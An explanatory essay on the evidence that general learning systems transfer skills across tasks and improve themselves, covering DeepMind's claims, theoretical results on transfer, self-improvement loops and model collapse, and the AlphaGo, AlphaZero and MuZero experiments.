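# From specialised algorithms to general learning systems: the evidence for transfer across tasks and for self-improvement

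## The argument for general learning systems, and what its terms mean

A general learning system is a computer program that acquires its abilities from data or experience, using a method that its makers did not design for just one task. AI developers have long argued that such systems could take on major scientific and social problems and would keep improving themselves. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, made an early and influential statement of this case on 27 January 2016, when it announced AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at the board game Go. Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that, because the program's methods were general-purpose, the company hoped one day to extend them to pressing problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis".

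AlphaGo was built around two neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple connected units, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set the strength of those connections. Training changes the parameters a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to what the trainers want. DeepMind first trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself, which is called self-play, and improved by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. DeepMind also used self-play games to train a "value network", which estimates the winner from any position.

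Describing later systems requires a few more terms. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. An agent is a system that acts, observes the result and acts again. A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a language model that make it an agent.

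### The claim and its restatements

Two versions of the AlphaGo announcement appeared on the same day. On Google's research blog, Silver and Hassabis wrote that general machine-learning techniques allowed the program to "improve itself, just by watching and playing games". In *AlphaGo*, written for a wider audience, Hassabis (2016) repeated the hope about climate and disease but said only that the techniques let the program "figure out for itself how to win at Go".

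DeepMind has restated the case several times since. A year later, Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017), in *DeepMind's work in 2016*, again named climate and disease and called for "general-purpose learning systems" that could develop their own understanding of a problem from scratch. They granted that anything most people would call intelligence was still a long way off. That October, Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, made the more conditional claim that society could benefit if similar techniques worked on other "structured problems", such as protein folding or the search for new materials.

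The most sweeping version of the argument came in a talk at CERN in September 2021. In *Real-world challenges for AGI*, Kavukcuoglu (2021) argued that as algorithms become more general, they will solve more real-world problems and contribute to a system "that one day will help solve everything else, too". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) But Kavukcuoglu also listed transfer, the change in performance on one task that comes from training on others, among the unsolved problems.

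None of these statements sets the argument out in steps. Put together, they give four premises:

1. The learning method is not tied to one task.
2. Training on many tasks builds abilities that carry over to new ones.
3. People can therefore apply such a system to major problems, such as disease and climate change.
4. The system keeps improving itself.

Some of these premises can be true without the others. The third could follow from the first alone, if a company used one method to train a new system for every problem that offers enough data and a usable score. Kavukcuoglu's examples are of this kind. DeepMind took models of the type that generates images and video and trained them on radar maps to forecast heavy rain over the next 90 minutes. It also used reinforcement learning algorithms, first developed for robotics, to control the shape of the plasma in a fusion experiment. Neither case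 requires a system that is good at forecasting rain to be any better at controlling plasma. Self-improvement is also separate, since a program could keep getting better at Go indefinitely without learning anything about disease.

The argument has also come to rely more on transfer. In January 2017 DeepMind wanted a system that works each problem out from scratch, which does not need transfer. By March 2026 Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, conceded that the company's scientific models "are highly specialized" and said that breakthroughs such as limitless clean energy would need general systems able to find connections between subject areas, which would require transfer. He still expected the general system to call on specialised tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

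### Three meanings of "general"

A method can be general even if each system it produces is narrow. DeepMind trained AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, separately on Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), using the same algorithm each time. Each resulting system could play only the game it was trained on.

One trained system can also cover many tasks, such as a language model that translates, summarises and writes computer code. Developers achieve this breadth through multi-task training, in which one system trains on many tasks at once and the tasks share its parameters. Breadth alone is weak evidence that the system can handle new tasks, because it may have trained on every task it performs.

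Success on tasks that a system never trained on is a much harder standard. The handyman meets it when he repairs a kind of boiler that nobody has shown him. To test for it, researchers need held-out tasks, which they have not used to train the system or to choose between versions of it. The second condition matters because developers, as well as training data, can prepare a system for a task. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from situations that are new to its developers too.

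Chollet also ranks systems by how widely they generalise. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as sorting unseen photographs of cats and dogs after training on others. Broad generalisation means handling a whole family of related tasks without further human help. A system that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019, living things were the only examples Chollet knew of.

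Hassabis and colleagues reported that "AlphaGo-like techniques" had improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres by 15%. Two years later, Chollet wrote that, to his knowledge, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. These statements can both be true because a method is distinct from a system trained with it. DeepMind reused techniques, while the trained Go player still played only Go.

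### Three meanings of "self-improving"

In its weakest sense, the phrase describes any system that learns from its own experience, as a tennis player improves by playing matches, so it covers all reinforcement learning.

In a stronger sense, a system improves itself when it produces its own training data or proposes changes to its own code, much as a student might write and mark her own practice papers, then study her mistakes. AlphaGo trained partly on games it played against itself, and AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, used no human games. In a self-improvement loop, a system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or its training data, scores them and keeps some. The part that proposes the changes is called the improver.

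Recursive self-improvement also requires that the gains make the system better at producing further gains. A student would be doing this if she used what she had learned to devise a better way of studying, and then used that method to devise an even better one. AlphaGo Zero partly meets this requirement because, as Silver and Hassabis explained, it generated better games to learn from as it became a stronger player. But it did not change the learning procedure that DeepMind's researchers had written, and people designed the next version.

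Researchers cannot use a rising score to distinguish these cases, since practice alone will raise it. Nor can they rule out recursion when the score flattens, because the remaining gains may be harder to find. To test for recursion, they would have to give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and the same budget, then see which one improves the system more. The phrase "improve itself" in the 2016 announcement accurately described practice and self-made data. It can also suggest recursion, but AlphaGo supplied no evidence of that.

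### Rival views of general ability

**Reward as a sufficient objective.** *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a bolder case for general methods. It defines an agent as a function α that chooses each action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. Formally, Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where the history Hₜ is the sequence O₁, A₁, …, Oₜ of observations and actions. The environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward, and the agent's objective is to maximise the accumulated reward. For AlphaZero, the reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

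They hypothesise that the abilities people associate with intelligence can all arise from pursuing one such objective, if the environment is rich enough. A squirrel whose only objective is to minimise hunger must still recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels. Even an agent rewarded +1 for each round pebble it collects could eventually need tools, persuasion and a company that collects pebbles. On this view, transfer needs no separate explanation, because an animal that eats fruit meets a new tree every day and must apply what it learned from earlier ones within its own lifetime.

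Part of this is nearly true by definition, because if an agent can earn the reward only by planning, any agent that earns it must plan. The further conjecture, that trial-and-error learners will reach such behaviour in practice, needs empirical evidence, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience that would take. They also acknowledge that their examples, from board games, Atari video games and robotic gripping, are far narrower than natural environments.

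The data scientist Herbert Roitblat raised a different difficulty in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists*. Reinforcement learning starts from a given set of actions and a given reward, and Roitblat argued that supplying these is the problem of general intelligence. The philosopher Patricia Churchland tended to see the paper as a milestone, though she wanted the reward to include the welfare of offspring, mates and friends. Roitblat's objection seems the more serious one for the hope that general learning systems will help with disease and climate, because medicine lacks the complete rules and undisputed winner that Go has.

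**Efficiency in acquiring skills.** Chollet worries that high skill proves little about a system's ability to generalise, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. In the extreme case, a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one could master any video game if it held enough situations, yet it would have almost no ability to generalise. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play and handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

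Chollet accordingly defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, across a stated range of tasks and allowing for how unfamiliar they are. On this definition, two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times more practice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that, because the definition is tied to Chollet's own ARC puzzles, applying it may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't refute the point that a system can gain skill through extensive prior knowledge or practice without being highly intelligent.

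Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and long-time head of AI research at Meta, rejects the goal of general intelligence, arguing that all intelligence is specialised. "There is no such thing as general intelligence", he said on a podcast in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argues that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive the problems they are unable to solve. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

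*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague, 2026) argues that even if people could learn any task in principle, limits on time and memory confine them to a small fraction of possible problems. It also argues that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because it ignores what learning one task can teach about another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that multi-task training can help when tasks share structure. Their concern is negative transfer, which is worse performance on one task caused by training on others, and which can occur when tasks compete for a network's capacity. They expect an AI that both folds laundry and predicts how proteins fold to do worse on proteins than a specialist system.

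They criticise the idea of a single system that does everything best. They accept general-purpose methods, and agree that approaches which scale with computing power tend to beat those built on expert knowledge of a field. They propose instead to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to surpass people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect that speed to come from generic knowledge acquired beforehand, so their proposal also relies on transfer.

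General ability might also be spread across many specialised services instead of residing in a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One of these tasks is developing new services. A translation service could draw on deep knowledge of history and chemistry but still only translate. Drexler also distinguishes learning from competence, since a fully general learning algorithm makes any particular skill possible but doesn't guarantee it.

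Developers have since moved towards training one broad model at great expense and adapting it to many uses, which fits poorly with building a separate system from scratch for each job. However, the services idea does not require systems to be built that way. Drexler revisited it four years later with large language models in mind, in a follow-up also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*.

Drexler's account changes the fourth premise most. He describes recursive improvement as the automation of AI research, in which tools across the field help to build better tools and people can still guide the work. AI could therefore speed up its own development even if no individual system rewrote itself or became better at improving itself.

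## What theory says about transfer and about systems that improve themselves

No learning method beats guesswork on every possible problem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved this for programs that learn from examples. Loosely speaking, if we count only mistakes on cases outside the training data, any algorithm A beats any other algorithm B on as many possible problems as B beats A. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching result for optimisation, the search for the input that gives the best value of some function. Averaged over all possible functions, every search method performs equally well, including picking inputs at random.

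These "no free lunch" theorems look like bad news for anyone hoping to build a general learner. How bad depends on what they assume.

### A toy case of no free lunch

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version small enough to check by hand. On each of three mornings, a learner guesses whether the oatmeal will be tasty (1) or not (0), knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories. The table shows the number of wrong guesses made by two strategies, "always guess 1" and "repeat yesterday" (which guesses 1 on the first day).

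| History | Always guess 1 | Repeat yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 2 | 3 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

All 128 possible strategies, including these two, are wrong 12 times out of 24. Whatever has happened so far, equal numbers of histories continue with a 1 and with a 0, so past breakfasts carry no information about the next one.

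A little structure in the world is enough to make one learner better than another. Suppose the oatmeal changes at most once in the three days, which rules out 101 and 010. Over the six remaining histories, "always guess 1" makes 9 mistakes in total and "repeat yesterday" makes 7.

The No Free Lunch theorems give every conceivable problem equal weight, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) treats the equal weighting as a tool for proofs, and Wolpert has never defended it as a description of the world. Optimists tend to overlook his warning that showing real problems are not spread evenly does not establish which algorithm suits them. That depends on how well an algorithm's built-in assumptions match the problems it is applied to. For example, if someone ate oatmeal every other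 day, their breakfasts would have structure, but an algorithm that predicted a repeat of yesterday would always be wrong.

There is some evidence that neural networks' preference for simple patterns matches the structure of real data across many fields. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Random data almost never compress: at most 1 in 512 random strings has a program even ten bits shorter than itself. Real datasets compress a great deal, and neural networks favour compressible patterns. The researchers rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into the shape of images and fed them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the researchers could derive mathematical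 guarantees of the networks' accuracy on unseen rows. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes a language model that was trained only to complete text but forecast numerical time series competitively with purpose-built models.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a system cannot learn the right preferences from experience alone. For example, a learner that had watched a thousand kitchens for three days each would still face eight possible histories in the next kitchen, and counting alone would give it no reason to favour any of them. Past tasks can help only if they are related to the new one and the learner starts with a preference that fits that relationship. They propose a preference for short programs, but concede that a program's length depends on the programming language. They therefore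 measure length relative to all the information the learner already has.

The theorems provide little evidence about whether general systems will help with disease and climate. They rule out a learner that does well on every conceivable problem, but developers do not need one. Whether protein folding and weather share enough structure for one to help with the other depends on facts about proteins and weather that the theorems do not cover.

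### When many tasks help with a new one

Mathematicians prove guarantees about transfer by assuming that tasks are related, an assumption absent from the no-free-lunch theorems. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) assumes that all tasks come from one "environment", a fixed source that produces tasks at random. One example is recognising handwritten characters, where straightening and centring the image helps with every letter. Another is diagnosing many diseases from the same set of pathology tests.

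In Baxter's analysis of neural networks, the number of examples needed for each task scales as a + b/T, where T is the number of tasks. The term a is the number of examples that would suffice if the right features were already known, and b measures how complex the possible features are. With enough tasks, each one needs almost no extra examples to find the features. Baxter also describes an experiment in which a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

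Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, sharpened the result. They split a predictor into a shared part, which turns raw input into features, and a small task-specific part, which turns features into an answer. They then bounded the error gap, meaning how much worse the trained system does than the best possible system of the same design. Leaving out constants, the gap per task is at most of order

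√(C/(nT)) + √(k/n),

where n is the number of examples per task, C the complexity of the shared part and k that of the task-specific part.

If C = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 1,000, then with a single task the shared part contributes √10 ≈ 3.16 and the task-specific part 0.1. Errors here run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 3.26 carries no information. With 1,000 tasks, the shared part falls to √0.01 = 0.1 and the total to 0.2. Reducing the shared part to 0.1 with a single task would take a million examples of that task. Adding more tasks can't bring the total below 0.1, because the task-specific part stays at 0.1.

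That calculation covers the tasks in the training set. For a new task, the shared term that Maurer and colleagues derive typically shrinks only with the number of tasks, as √(C/T). With the same thousand tasks, the term is 3.16 again, and a developer would need a million tasks to reduce it to 0.1. Extra examples of old tasks don't reduce it, because they add little information about how varied the source's tasks are.

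Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, recovered the faster rate by adding a requirement that the training tasks be diverse. They write ν for how well those tasks cover the shared features, and m for the number of examples of the new task. Their bound is of order

(1/ν)·√((C + kT)/(nT)) + √(k/m).

With the numbers above, m = 1,000 and ν = 1, the bound is about 0.24. If the training tasks cover the features poorly, so that ν = 0.1, it rises to about 1.5 and is again uninformative. A thousand near-copies of one task therefore help much less than a thousand different tasks.

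All of this depends on the new task resembling the old ones. Baxter and Maurer and colleagues assume that the new task comes from the same random source as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues drop this assumption but require the new task to use the same features and the same distribution of inputs. A thousand tasks in reading chest X-rays might meet these conditions for one more X-ray task, but they would offer no guarantee for a task about ocean currents.

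The error gap is also relative to the best that one shared part can do. If two tasks need conflicting features, that best may itself be poor, so a tiny gap is compatible with bad performance on both. The negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues expect between folding laundry and predicting protein shapes is therefore still possible. The benefit of sharing also depends on the data. In one case that Maurer and colleagues work out, with very many training tasks, the multi-task bound is √(K/d) times the usual single-task one, where d is the number of dimensions in the data and K the number of shared features. With K = 10 and d = 1,000, the bound is ten times smaller. But when the data have only about K dimensions, sharing has little to offer, and they conclude that multi-task training isn't worth the extra computing.

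Since these bounds are upper limits, a large bound does not prove that transfer will fail. Only experiments on held-out tasks can show how much transfer a real system achieves.

### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The argument for open-ended self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. This conclusion follows from the definition, but it leaves open how a machine would determine that a new design was better, and whether each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

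Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the strictest possible answer to the problem of knowing. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a list of axioms. These describe its hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever is known about its surroundings, and its own code. Its goal is to maximise utility, typically the expected total of all future rewards:

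u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present moment and T the end of the machine's life. The searcher works through pairs, each made of a possible new program and a possible proof. When it finds a proof that switching to the new program now would yield more utility than carrying on unchanged, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

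If the machine keeps its current code, it also keeps looking for a better rewrite. A proof that switching now is better than carrying on unchanged therefore also proves that switching is better than waiting for another rewrite. From this, Schmidhuber derives the theorem that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and resources, so it can't get stuck by accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one.

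The drawback is that a Gödel machine must reject any improvement it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements with no proof inside the system, and some of these could concern useful rewrites. A machine with limited time must also pass over rewrites whose proofs are too long to find, so it might avoid every bad change and still never rewrite itself. Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, people can't do much either. That seems wrong for engineering, where people adopt changes because they worked in trials.

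Modern self-improving systems no longer require proof that a change is an improvement. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe how the builders of these systems rely on statistical estimates and test scores instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, edits its own code and keeps edits according to benchmark results. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

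They also suggest that a system can keep improving itself only above a certain threshold, by analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that an automaton below some critical size can build only simpler automata. They propose that an AI system reaches this threshold when it can simulate its own workings. However, their formal argument concerns a system that can rewrite itself completely, and it is hard to see why a system would need to simulate itself to make partial improvements. Developers improve neural networks every year without being able to describe fully how the networks work.

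### The gap between judging and producing

Once tests replace proofs, a self-improvement loop is limited by the quality of its verifier, which decides whether an output is good. The verifier may be a proof checker, a set of software tests or another model. A model that acts as its own verifier can improve through self-training only where it judges answers better than it produces them. This margin is called the generation-verification gap. Sudoku is a familiar example, because checking a finished grid takes much less effort than filling one in.

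Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right. Its verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 360 right answers and 120 wrong ones pass. The accepted set is 75% right, and fine-tuning on it could lift the model from 40% towards 75%. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the accepted set would be 40% right, and fine-tuning on it would not improve the model's accuracy.

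A second round may add nothing, even with the better verifier. If the model now reproduces the accepted mixture of right and wrong answers, and the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict, every answer passes and accuracy stays at 75%. The remaining mistakes are those the verifier cannot catch, so more progress would need a better verifier, or new right answers that the model reaches by generalising from the old ones. This is one plausible reason why, as Zhang and colleagues report, methods in which a model revises its own text tend to level off after a few rounds.

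The published record fits this account. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked verifiers from proof checkers, the most reliable, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work. They found that demonstrated self-improvement was stronger where the verifier was more reliable. A single annotator checked the classification, and most of the papers were only months old, so the finding is more a broad reading of the field than a measurement. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision improved fluency, style and terminology, but improved faithfulness to the original, which is harder to judge, much less.

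### Model collapse, and what prevents it

A system that trains on its own output without checking it can get worse. Suppose 1% of the medical cases a model generates involve a rare disease, and its successor trains on 100 of those cases. The chance that none of them includes the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never generates a case of the disease, and neither does any model trained on its output. Over many generations, such losses leave only the most common patterns. Researchers call this process model collapse, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a separate obstacle because it could degrade even a system that understood itself perfectly.

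Fresh data change the outcome. Suppose that a share f of each generation's training data is real. Let V be the variance of the model's error about how common the disease is, and v the variance that each round of random sampling adds. Then, approximately,

V(next) = (1 − f)²·V + v.

With no real data, V grows by about v every round. It levels off at about 5.3v if 10% of the data is real, and at about 1.3v if half is. A steady supply of real cases also allows a disease that has dropped out of the data to reappear.

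However, Dohmatob and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two results are compatible because fresh data dilute random and systematic errors differently. If the synthetic cases come from a model that consistently overstates one symptom, the mixture still overstates it by (1 − f) times as much, however many cases it contains.

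An outside verifier can remove systematic errors because it adds information that the model lacks. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games without getting worse because the rules of Go determined who won each one. But a verifier can only choose among the outputs a model produces, so filtering can't restore a rare disease that no longer appears in them.

### Whether progress speeds itself up

Even with a perfect verifier, improvements might become harder to find faster than the system becomes better at finding them. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, framed Good's argument in these terms, as a question about the growth rates that come from reinvesting intelligence in producing more intelligence. A standard economic model of research makes the question precise. Let A be capability and R research effort. Then

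growth rate of A = c·R^λ·A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It equals 1 if doubling the effort doubles progress, and is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

R depends on hiring while people do the research, but it rises with A once AI does the research. If R rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up only if λ/β is greater than 1. The same condition applies to the automated research that Drexler describes.

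If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a ratio of 2, and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The infinite series adds up to only 41 months, so some assumption must fail before then. If β is instead 1.5, a ratio of about 0.67, successive doublings take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months. Capability still rises without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

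Progress can suddenly speed up whether the ratio is above or below 1. If handing research to AI multiplied research effort tenfold overnight, the growth rate would also jump tenfold when λ = 1. With a ratio below 1, growth would then slow as ideas became harder to find. Measured acceleration inside AI companies is therefore not enough to show that the ratio exceeds 1.

Limited computing power makes sustained acceleration harder, because AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as ideas to test. A simple way to model this is R = A^α·K^(1−α), where K is the computing power available for experiments and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on ideas. If K stays fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes αλ/β > 1. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and α = 0.4, that ratio is 0.8, so the doubling times that shrank from 12 months to 4.2 now lengthen slightly, from 12 months to 12.9 and then 13.8.

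The limit is even tighter if every idea needs a fixed amount of computing. Extra AI researchers would then have to wait for chips, and over the long run capability could grow only λ/β times as fast as K. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments, but this would help less if the important experiments had to be as large as the biggest models.

Nobody has established the value of λ/β for AI research. Over a period of steady growth, the ratio equals the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of research effort, so the estimate depends on how effort is measured. If capability doubles every year, the number of researchers every two years and their computing power every eight months, the ratio is 2 when effort is measured by researchers and 0.67 when it is measured by computing power. Estimates for different kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, with wide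 margins of error, and they come from periods when people did most of the research. Any acceleration from a ratio above 1 would eventually end, because β must rise as programs approach the best performance their hardware allows.

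## One learning method retrained for each game

The first premise of the argument, that one learning method can serve many tasks, is the easiest to test. Researchers keep the method fixed, change the task and check whether the method still performs well. From 2015 onwards, DeepMind and its collaborators ran such experiments on video games, board games and simulated robots, training a network from scratch for every task.

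### Atari games from pixels

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, tested a program named DQN on 49 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The program received the screen image, the score, the number of available actions and the number of lives left, but no information about what each action did.

DQN learns a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future score if the player takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. After each move, training pulls the estimate towards a target,

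r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ = 0.99 makes later points count slightly less. Suppose the program expected 5 points from moving left, gained 1, and now expects 6 from its best next move. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so its estimate for moving left goes up.

Mnih and colleagues used the same network design, learning algorithm and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the size of each learning step) for every game. They selected the hyperparameters by trying out values on five of the games, so the other 44 were a fair test of whether the method works on games it was not tuned for.

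DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It scored above 75% on 29 games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. It did badly at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning. It also needed about 38 days of play per game, while the tester had practised each game for about two hours. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account how much experience a system needs, so by that definition DQN did poorly even on games where it matched the tester's score.

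### The AlphaZero loop

For board games DeepMind used a different method, which adds a search through possible continuations. It developed the method for Go, in AlphaGo Zero, and then removed the parts specific to Go to make AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that works as follows:

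1. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, between −1 (loss) and +1 (win).
2. The program runs 800 simulations from that position. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good forecasts, and that the search has tried less often. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
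3. The program chooses its move using π. It does this for both sides until the game ends, and the rules then give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

In symbols, training reduces the loss

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the last term discourages very large ones.

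Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search finds that the first move loses a piece several turns later, and its 800 simulations are split 200, 560 and 40 among the moves. Then π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and training raises the probability that the network gives the second move. When a similar position comes up, the network favours that move immediately, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

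The network improves by copying the search because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. The search looks ahead, averages many forecasts so that their errors partly cancel, and sometimes reaches finished games, which the rules score exactly. Self-play becomes self-improvement because a better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy.

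AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network with a new one only after the new one beat it by a set margin. AlphaZero dropped this check and updated one network continually.

### AlphaGo Zero's rating curve

Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games for every loss. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) rates the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui at 3,144, and the one that beat the world champion Lee Sedol at 3,739. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and passed the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours. After three days it beat that version 100 games to 0. A longer run reached 5,185 after 40 days.

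After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once.

The program improved quickly at first and then more slowly. It went from random play to a rating of 3,739 in the first day and a half, then gained roughly 1,450 points over the remaining weeks of the longer run. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos pointed out in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) that the program had needed about five million games, vastly more than Lee Sedol ever played. The ratings come from matches between Go programs, mostly versions of AlphaGo, so they measure strength against such programs.

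### Three games with the same settings

Silver and colleagues then trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games and had each copy play a 100-game match against a leading program for its game.

| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
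| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times look short because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. The Go result is also less impressive than it looks, because DeepMind had trained its strongest Go programs for 100 times as long, and Silver and colleagues did not repeat that longer training.

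AlphaZero used the same algorithm, network design and hyperparameters for every game, except that the random noise that encourages exploration was scaled to the game's typical number of legal moves. People still supplied the exact rules of each game and a way to encode its positions as grids of numbers, but no strategy, whereas Stockfish relied on decades of hand-built chess knowledge. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's network must have been much better at selecting which lines to examine.

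Before AlphaZero, programmers had built strong chess and shogi programs with techniques specific to each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong.

Three features of board games made this possible. The rules are exact, so the search can work out what any sequence of moves leads to. Practice games required only computing time, and AlphaZero played about 1,400 games of chess a second. The rules also settle the result of each finished game, so the loop has an error-free verifier. A drug trial has none of these features. DeepMind later applied AlphaZero to scientific problems that it could recast as games, such as matrix multiplication in AlphaTensor.

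### Planning without the rules

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, relaxes the requirement for exact rules. AlphaZero's search uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all of these with a learned model made of three functions:

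- s⁰ = h(observations) turns what the program has seen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward and the next hidden state if the player takes action aᵏ.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives the move probabilities and the forecast of the result, as in AlphaZero.

Training only requires the model to predict rewards, results and the search's move choices over five imagined steps at a time, so the hidden state does not have to resemble a board or a screen.

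MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program. It beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play.

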